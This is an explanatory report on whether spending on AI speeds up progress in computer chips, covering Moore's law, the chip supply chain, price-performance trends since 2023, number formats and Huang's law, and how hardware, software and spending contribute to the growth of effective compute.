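# Hardware feedback loops: does demand for AI computing speed up progress in chips?

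## How spending on AI could speed up computer hardware

A hardware feedback loop is a cycle in which demand for computer chips changes their supply, which then raises demand again. Companies that build AI systems spend heavily on specialised chips, and their money pays for chip factories and research. This could make computing cheaper or more plentiful, and developers could use it to build better AI, which would attract more spending. Forecasters disagree about how strong this cycle is. Much of the disagreement is about whether more money makes chips improve faster or only buys more chips of the kind that would have existed anyway.

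### Measuring computing power

Physical compute is the amount of calculation that chips carry out, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a realistic speed for a recent AI chip, a chip performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

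Better software gets more out of the same calculation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore works with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten. For the largest training run (the process of fitting an AI model to data), Davidson writes effective compute as a product:

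effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a developer doubles its spending while FLOP per dollar rises by 50% and algorithms become twice as efficient. Its effective compute grows sixfold (2 × 1.5 × 2). The 1.5 is hardware progress, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much spending can increase it.

The usual measure of hardware progress is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after inflation (FLOP/$). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a graphics chip's FLOP/s by its price in 2024 dollars. The price is what the buyer pays, so the result depends on the seller's profit as well as on the engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since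 2023.

A better chip design improves only new chips, whereas a better algorithm can also raise the output of every chip already installed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reflects this difference in its equations by applying hardware gains only to new purchases.

### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known description of progress in chips, began as a point about manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a more complicated circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the yield (the share of chips that work) drops, and past some point the cost per component rises again.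 In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. He projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

The forecast proved roughly right, and Moore, by then at Intel, revised it. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its causes. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together, which left a factor of roughly 100. Moore attributed this to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly using less of the chip's surface for wiring and insulation. He thought cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four, so he expected the doubling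 time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the 1970s.

Neither forecast was about FLOP/$. People have since used "Moore's law" for several trends, including chip speed, and these have not always moved together.

### From AI developers to lithography machines

Making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, and no single company or country can do all of it for every kind of chip. Money spent on AI therefore passes through many companies.

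The spending starts with AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and with cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres and rent out computing. They want accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Chip designers work out the circuits. NVIDIA sells accelerators called GPUs, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent. Chip design is mostly research work. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), 31,000 of the company's roughly 42,000 employees work in research and development.

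NVIDIA relies on foundries, companies that manufacture chips others have designed, to print its circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry, and Samsung of South Korea is another. Each generation of their manufacturing technology is called a process node, and a new node usually packs transistors more densely. To print the finest patterns, foundries need machines that project extreme ultraviolet light onto the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. How fast transistors can shrink depends largely on these machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* shows €4.7 billion of research spending on €32.7 billion of sales.

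SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Memory speed matters a good deal in practice. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk reported that even the most efficient AI models spent 40 percent of their training time fetching data from memory. Advanced packaging plants then join processors and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC also does about 90 percent of this step, by Akimitsu's figures.

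An accelerator needs all of these inputs. If foundries double their output of processors but packaging plants don't increase theirs, the number of finished accelerators stays the same. A scarce input can limit production in this way even when it is cheap. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that, for a small change in an input's price, the percentage change in a product's cost equals the percentage change in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 2 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds only 0.2 percent to the cost of the chip, but running out of it stops production.

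### How the money travels

When AI developers spend more, they or their cloud providers place larger orders with chip designers, who place larger orders with foundries, memory makers and packaging plants. To secure capacity in periods of growth, NVIDIA may place non-cancellable orders for components long in advance, pay premiums or put down deposits. Foundries in turn order machines, and the demand has reached machine makers such as ASML. AFP's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reported that ASML's profit rose from €7.6 billion in 2024 to €9.6 billion in 2025 and that the company predicted further growth from AI.

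Larger sales bring profits, which can pay for research and factories. NVIDIA earned $130 billion of operating income on $216 billion of revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. But companies do not have to reinvest such profits in chips, and NVIDIA returned $41 billion to its shareholders that year. NVIDIA also cannot expand production alone, because TSMC and the memory makers have to believe that demand will last long enough to recover the cost of a new factory.

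If foundries expand, or if research produces better designs, developers get more computing and can train larger models and serve more users. If customers find the results worth paying for, their payments and money from hopeful investors finance another round of spending. NVIDIA describes the loop this way: "Compute produces intelligence, intelligence drives demand, and demand drives more compute." But NVIDIA sells the chips, and its description leaves out the ways the loop can stall. Better AI may earn less than it cost, foundries may limit their expansion, and additional research may produce little.

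AI can also speed up hardware progress by doing the work itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one loop in which AI systems design better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. AI contributes labour to these loops rather than money, but they face delays similar to those in the spending loop. Factories need many months to turn new chip technology into a stock of new chips, and new factories take years to build.

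### Price, capacity and technology

Higher demand can have three effects on the market for chips, and they arrive at different times.

The first effect is the price response, in which buyers pay more for the same amount of computing. Supply is nearly fixed when orders suddenly rise, so sellers can charge more, or keep their prices and let the queue grow. If they charge more, the additional money becomes profit. Prices can be far above the cost of production. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 71 percent for the fiscal year, meaning 71 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the direct cost of the goods.

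High profits give companies along the chip supply chain a reason to build factories and buy machines. This capacity response produces more chips of a given quality, which adds to the world's physical compute even if a dollar buys no more compute than before.

The technology response is a faster improvement in price-performance than would have happened without the additional demand. It could come from more research or from learning by doing, which is the fall in unit cost as producers gain experience. Capacity and technology overlap in practice, because when a foundry builds a factory for a new process node, the same investment adds capacity and improves the technology.

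A small example shows how much depends on which response occurs. Say a buyer has $30 million and accelerators cost $30,000 each, about what NVIDIA's H100 cost in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. It buys 1,000. The next year it doubles its budget to $60 million, and so does every other buyer. (If only one buyer did this, it could take chips away from the rest, and its own computing would double while the world's stayed the same.)

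| What happens | Price per chip | Chips bought | Speed per chip | Total speed | FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with $30 million | $30,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Prices double | $60,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Output doubles at the same price | $30,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Output doubles and price-performance rises by half | $30,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

*Speed and FLOP/$ are relative to the original chip.*

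If prices double, the buyer pays twice as much for the same amount of computing, whereas if output doubles, it gets twice the computing for twice the money. If chips also become 50% faster at the same price, it gets three times the computing, but only a factor of 1.5 comes from better value. A buyer that had kept spending $30 million would also have got 1.5 times the computing.

Some or all of the 1.5-fold improvement might have happened without the additional demand. A 50 percent improvement is about one year's progress at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023. If chips would have improved that much anyway, the technology response in the example is zero. If they would have improved by 30 percent, the additional demand made them about 15 percent better than they would otherwise have been (1.5 divided by 1.3). The size of this response is hard to settle because nobody can observe how much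 chips would have improved without the AI boom.

Prices can also hide technical progress. If a new chip is 50% faster but costs 50% more, FLOP/$ stays the same even though the hardware has improved. Part of a later rise in FLOP/$ could then come from sellers cutting their margins.

### What "speeding up" can mean

The claim that AI demand is speeding up hardware may mean that the world gets more chips, that FLOP/$ improves faster, or that transistors improve faster, and each of these needs different evidence.

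An increase in the number of chips is the easiest of the three to explain, since factories can make more of an existing design. Total computing power then grows quickly while the price-performance trend stays the same. The number of chips sold therefore does not show whether the technology is improving faster.

FLOP/$ can improve without any change in the transistor. Designers can devote more of a chip to the arithmetic that AI uses, or stack circuits in layers. NVIDIA's strategy is to "outpace Moore's Law" through gains in architecture, chip design, whole systems, the links between chips, algorithms and software. The software gains would not show up in FLOP/$. NVIDIA cites tests in which its GB300 system cut the cost of producing a token, a small piece of text, by up to 35 times compared with the earlier Hopper generation. By Epoch AI's measure of a chip's peak arithmetic speed per dollar,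 the GB300 was about 2.3 times as good as the Hopper-generation H100 in late 2025. The 35-times figure is a best case for a complete system with its memory, networking and software, so it would badly overstate progress in the chip alone.

Transistors can also improve without making computing cheaper. The number of transistors on the best chips kept rising after 2011, but the cost of each one stopped falling that year, according to industry figures that Asterisk cites. Over the longer run, GPU speeds still doubled roughly every two years, helped by smaller transistors and more processing cores. So a denser process node is weak evidence of cheaper computing, and a rise in FLOP/$ does little to show that AI spending has made transistors shrink faster.

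### Two starting points

Many forecasts treat hardware progress as exogenous, the economists' term for a trend set by forces outside the thing being studied. On this view, spending on AI buys more hardware but barely changes how fast hardware improves. There are good reasons to start with this assumption. Chips improved at a fairly regular rate for decades before AI developers were important customers. Each process node builds on the previous one, and engineers need time to find and remove defects however much money they have. Moore's 1975 revision of his forecast is also consistent with this view, because he expected progress to slow as one technical source of improvement ran out, even though he saw no shortage of uses for chips.

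The opposite assumption is that companies improve chips because customers will pay for better ones, which makes the trend endogenous. Moore's papers also support this reading. In 1965 Moore wrote that manufacturers could raise yields "as high as is economically justified", with engineering effort and no new fundamental research. Ten years later he expected defects to keep falling for as long as the gain justified the effort. Davidson and *GATE* both model hardware efficiency as depending on research spending.

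The history of the GPU gives this view some support. NVIDIA dates the "Big Bang" of AI to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on its chips, won an image-recognition contest. In 2017, the company introduced its first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits made for AI. Customers' needs evidently changed what designers worked on, though this took some years. This doesn't show that the overall pace of improvement changed, because the same engineers might have found equally large gains for other customers.

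The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's law, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy that challenged engineers to deliver breakthroughs on schedule. This could be evidence for or against the idea that more demand speeds up progress. Companies kept to the schedule because they expected to sell the chips, so demand mattered. But if they spent exactly what it took to meet it, additional demand may have had little effect on when the chips arrived.

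Demand for chips and spending on research grew along with the technology for most of the period, so the historical curve would look much the same whether progress had its own pace or was driven by steadily growing demand. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only when demand departs from its earlier trend. The AI boom is such a departure, but it is still recent for an industry that needs years to build a factory.

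## How fast computing power per dollar has improved

In the years before the AI boom, the computing speed a dollar bought doubled roughly every two to two and a half years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, collected data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/$ doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33 percent a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40 percent a year. If AI spending has made chips improve faster, growth measured from 2023 onwards should exceed these rates by more than the uncertainty in the figures.

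### What the average dollar has bought since 2023

Most studies of price-performance count each chip model once, however few of them a company sells. Epoch AI instead estimated what the average dollar bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It combined sales and price estimates for 24 accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, using this formula:

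performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums cover all the chips sold in the quarter. Suppose buyers spend $3 billion on a chip that delivers 1 unit of performance per dollar and $1 billion on another that delivers 5. The average is 2 units per dollar (8 billion units divided by $4 billion). Because the average is weighted by spending, a chip that is excellent value but hardly sells has little effect on it.

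Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by bit width, the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips can usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because each number is half the size. Multiplying by the bit width cancels this out, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits gets the same score for both.

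By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025, adjusted for inflation. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, growth was 45 percent a year.

Most of that growth came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until then, and roughly doubled each year afterward. In the third quarter of 2024, the older H100 and H200 accounted for $23 billion of the $32 billion that Epoch AI counts. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for $48 billion of $60 billion.

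Price-performance improved more in the year when spending grew less. From 2023 to 2024, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data tripled, from $39 billion to $120 billion, but the average dollar bought only 23 percent more performance. In 2025, spending rose another 63 percent and the average dollar bought 91 percent more. Any effect of demand on chip technology would take years to appear, so this isn't evidence against one. But NVIDIA was already selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, less than two years after orders surged, so it had probably settled much of the design before the extra revenue arrived.

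Some of the measured improvement came from lower prices and inflation. The H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip did not change. Its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest of the increase.

### NVIDIA's data-centre chips since 2007

A longer series makes it easier to see how the parts of a chip have improved at different rates. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. They measured arithmetic speed separately for 16-bit (FP16) and 32-bit (FP32) numbers, and also fitted trends to just the fastest GPU of each year.

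| | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Doubling time, fastest GPU each year (years) | Yearly gain per dollar, all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 | 1.32 | 41% |
| FP32 speed | 1.67 | 1.52 | 31% |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 | 8% |
| Launch price | 5.03 | 3.39 | |
| Power consumption | 15 | 8.45 | |

*Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.*

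Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than price, so a dollar buys far more of it than it used to. FP16 speed per dollar doubles about every two years, but memory bandwidth per dollar grows only 8 percent a year and takes about nine years to double. A program that spends much of its time waiting for data will therefore have gained less than the trend in arithmetic speed per dollar suggests.

The fastest chips, which sell at a premium, have improved more quickly than the rest, but their prices have also risen more quickly. As a result, their arithmetic speed per dollar has grown two or three percentage points more slowly than that of NVIDIA's whole data-centre range.

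Del Sozzo and colleagues compare these rates with lower ones from earlier Epoch AI studies, which put growth in speed per dollar at 30 percent a year for both formats. Those studies covered about 170 devices from several makers, including many devices that few AI developers used. They also analysed ordinary arithmetic units separately from units specialised for AI, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the specialised units once a chip has them. Both approaches are reasonable, but the narrower sample is closer to what most AI developers bought, while the broader one describes the hardware industry.

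Part of the faster growth at FP16 comes from a one-time switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for earlier years. The price data are also weaker than the speed data. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best data-centre chips, and the study had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of its per-dollar results.

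### Smaller numbers and Huang's law

The computing power per dollar of NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, depends heavily on the number format. The speeds below come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the $50,000 price is a round figure for illustration.

| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Billion operations per second per dollar | Speed × bit width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 45 | 36,000 |
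| 8-bit | 4,500 | 90 | 36,000 |
| 4-bit | 14,000 | 280 | 56,000 |

Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with the B300's 4-bit speed would overstate the improvement in FLOP/$ by a factor of 6.2. At 49 percent a year, real progress would take more than four and a half years to produce a 6.2-fold gain.

Multiplying speed by bit width removes most of the distortion, but not all of it for the B300. This chip runs about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual twice, so its score (speed times bit width) is 56 percent higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the closely related GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which fits the 4-bit score and is well above what the 8-bit score would give. The choice of score affects the overall trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025. If the GB300 counts at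 its 8-bit score and everything else in Epoch AI's data stays the same, the fitted trend falls from 49 percent to about 40 percent a year.

It's not obvious which figure is better. Developers whose models work just as well with 4-bit numbers get the higher speed, and even the bit-width correction understates their benefit, but developers who need 8 or 16 bits don't get that speed. Either way, using fewer bits is a limited source of progress, because two more halvings would leave a single bit.

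The same issue affects Huang's law, an informal counterpart to Moore's law named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 presentation, NVIDIA reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, or growth of 138 percent a year. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which contributes a factor of four. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero, which contributes another factor of two. Without these two differences, the gain is about 130-fold.

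Huang's law also leaves out price. Epoch AI finds that the GB300, a newer chip than the B200, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, adjusted for inflation, and gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. Using 1,000 in a model of hardware price-performance would therefore be very misleading.

### Whose price, and whose speed?

Chip prices are at least as hard to compare as chip speeds. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar on Epoch AI's scale, while NVIDIA's GB200 delivered only 1.8 times. The gap mostly reflects how price was measured rather than the quality of the chips. Google did not sell the TPU v6e to outside customers during the period, so Epoch AI used what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's price includes NVIDIA's own profit. If Google had sold the chip at NVIDIA's gross margin of 71 percent, the TPU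 would have scored about 1.7, slightly below the GB200.

A company that starts making its own chips can get much better value without any technical progress. Average performance per dollar across all buyers also improves if such chips gain market share, and it can rise when a chip that offers poor value leaves the market. The H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for export to China, delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from Epoch AI's data by the end of the year.

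Developers who rent chips pay a price that also covers electricity, cooling and the cloud company's profit, and it can change while the purchase price stays the same. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour can perform 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If a shortage raises the rent to $3, the renter gets a third less computing per dollar from the same chip. Our World in Data and Epoch AI both use purchase prices, so their series don't reflect these changes.

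Performance per dollar has improved even more slowly for whole systems. Epoch AI found that each year the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold while their hardware costs doubled, which implies a gain of only about 25 percent a year in performance per dollar. The largest buyers may have seen less improvement per dollar than chip prices alone suggest.

All these figures use peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. This can make progress look too fast, because memory hasn't kept up with arithmetic, but it can also make progress look too slow. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li modelled how many requests the world's AI chips could serve when running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

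The difference comes from the workload. In Li's model, each request has about 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so performance depends heavily on the size and speed of memory and on the links between chips. By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s. When Epoch AI checked the model against an actual AI system, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted load, according to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The model also predicts a gain of only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin. The eightfold jump is therefore a poor guide to the normal pace.

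### Has the trend broken upward?

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with an interval of 36 to 66 percent. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a slower rate of 40 percent for machine-learning GPUs up to 2021. The difference is weak evidence that AI demand sped up progress, because the older rate lies inside Epoch AI's interval and was fitted to chip models rather than purchases.

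Comparing the P100 with the GB300 avoids part of this problem because it uses the same measure of performance at both ends of a longer period. Price-performance improved 37-fold in the nine years from 2016 to 2025, or 49 percent a year, the same as the rate since 2023. This comparison covers only two chips, and the early figure is for a single new chip instead of an average purchase. Still, if AI demand had sharply accelerated gains in price-performance after 2023, the recent rate should be well above the nine-year rate.

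Blackwell's gain in computing power per dollar roughly matches the old trend for machine-learning chips, given the time between releases. The H100 came out in 2022 and the Blackwell Ultra chips, which include the GB300, in 2025. Computing power per dollar rose about 2.9-fold between them, using the H100's 2023 price. At the old trend of 40 percent a year, that gain would take 3.2 years.

A statistical test can't do much better with this series. Epoch AI calculated its confidence interval by resampling the 12 quarterly figures, which captures how far they scatter around the fitted line, but the series includes only one large change of chip generation. The result also depends on the method. Growth from the first quarter to the last was about 40 percent a year, nine percentage points below the fitted rate, because the fitted line gives weight to the flat quarters at the start and the steep climb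 later.

So there is no clear acceleration, though a modest one is possible and could matter. If growth had risen from 40 to 55 percent a year, which is within the interval, chips would after ten years provide almost three times as much computing power per dollar as they would have at the old rate. Progress might also have slowed without the extra money.

### Transistor density and cost

Transistor density has improved more slowly than price-performance. NVIDIA's P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the H100, released six years later, has 80 billion on 814. Density rose from about 25 million to 98 million transistors per square millimetre, doubling roughly every three years. Moore forecast in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double every two years.

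Even less of the Blackwell generation's improvement came from smaller transistors. NVIDIA made Blackwell on a refined version of the H100's process node and joined two large pieces of silicon into one processor. The processor has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, but each piece has only about 30 percent more than the H100's single piece.

These counts help explain the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar between the P100 and the GB300. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as in 2016. Each transistor also delivers almost 15 times as much performance. Some of that comes from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, and more from design changes that favour the calculations used in AI.

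The price that buyers pay per transistor fell by about 10 percent a year after inflation. That price covers memory, packaging and NVIDIA's profit as well as the cost of making the transistors. Factory costs per transistor may well have fallen less, since the industry figures that Asterisk cited show no fall after 2011. By either measure, cheaper transistors explain only a small part of the improvement in AI chips.

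### Spending, chips and software

A large change in the price-performance trend might matter little if other factors drive most AI progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that since 2020, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Price-performance growth of 1.49-fold a year roughly accounts for the difference, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. The result is slightly above five, which is unsurprising because the estimates cover different periods.

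Estimates for software vary far more. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the results of many tests on a common scale, then separated the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. It found that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of capability. Multiplied together, the three factors (3.5 × 1.49 × 6) imply that effective compute grows about 31-fold a year.

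Other methods give very different estimates of software progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) notes that a well-known earlier study put it at about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The paper's own estimate is 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This is how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which is probably easier than reaching it first.

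Because the factors multiply, the table uses logarithms to compare their contributions. It shows this comparison for each software estimate, with the other two factors unchanged.

| Software gain per year | Share from spending | Share from price-performance | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 6-fold | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 16-fold | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| 60-fold | 22% | 7% | 71% |

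*Shares of growth in the effective compute of leading training runs, rounded.*

Price-performance contributes the least in every row. Under the sixfold software estimate, effective compute would have grown about 37-fold a year instead of 31-fold if price-performance had grown by 75 percent a year instead of 49. The difference would be noticeable, especially over several years, but spending and software would still have contributed more.

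The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for a little over 40 percent of the growth since 2024. It accounts for a smaller share of the growth in computing used to train frontier models, because leading developers have raised their training budgets faster than the world has raised its spending on chips.

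The prices that AI users pay also suggest that hardware plays a limited role. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. If chips contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year, everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins, together contributed a factor of three to seven.

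Evidence from Anthropic points the same way. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He has access to data that outsiders can only estimate. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 FLOP in training, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of other developers, training compute has grown less than fivefold a year and the software share is larger than the sixfold row suggests.

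Kaplan's article includes data on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The gains must have come from the later training. That training also uses computing, so not all of the improvement should be counted as better algorithms.

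Anthropic's recent acceleration also seems to have had little to do with larger training runs. METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI had sped up the research.

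Hardware still matters, because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, with labour fixed, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up software progress by 37 percent. If the developer also keeps spending on experiments constant, one year's improvement in price-performance speeds it up by about 20 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but it seems right that more compute speeds up software progress. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

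Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A developer that never made the larger run would see little benefit. The statistical split would count the whole gain as software progress, even though most of it depended on more computing power.

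## Why AI developers keep raising their spending on computing

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do much of the buying. They spent about $410 billion in 2025 on data centres, machines and other long-lived assets, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Both totals are higher than previously expected. In August 2025 Bloomberg expected a little over $344 billion for that year, according to *Techgigantene åpner lommeboken for kunstig intelligens* (Finansavisen, 2025), and in January 2026 the companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year.

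The table's spending figures come from Fitzgerald. Its figures for free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending, come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's growth rate comes from Martin (2026), *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*.

| | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
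|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | −2.1 | 135–145 |

*Billions of dollars.*

Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion between them that year. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, compared with total investment of $88 billion in 2026.

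Only part of this money buys chips. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centres. Microsoft spent about 75 percent of its capital budget on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 66 percent in the previous three quarters, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. These shares also cover ordinary processors, storage and cables, so accelerators get less. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the accelerators it tracks. Even if the four companies had bought all of them, the purchases would have made up less than half of their capital spending.

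The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. By late October 2026, the four and the cloud company Oracle had commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion was for future leases and $1.9 trillion for purchases. Alphabet's commitments had passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. Meta's had passed $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun and run for up to 30 years. These totals are a poor guide to next year's chip orders, since they include electricity and, at Alphabet and Amazon, payments for licensed content. Adding AI developers' commitments to them would count some of the same hardware twice. For example, Anthropic owes Google about $121 billion for computing, and Google has to buy the chips to provide it.

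Developers buy computing to build better models, serve paying customers and keep up with rivals. The evidence for the last motive is weaker than for the other two.

### Better models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent, and each further 11 percent cut takes another factor of ten. A developer that wants steady gains needs exponentially more computing, and has to spend more on it if chips and algorithms don't improve fast enough to meet that need.

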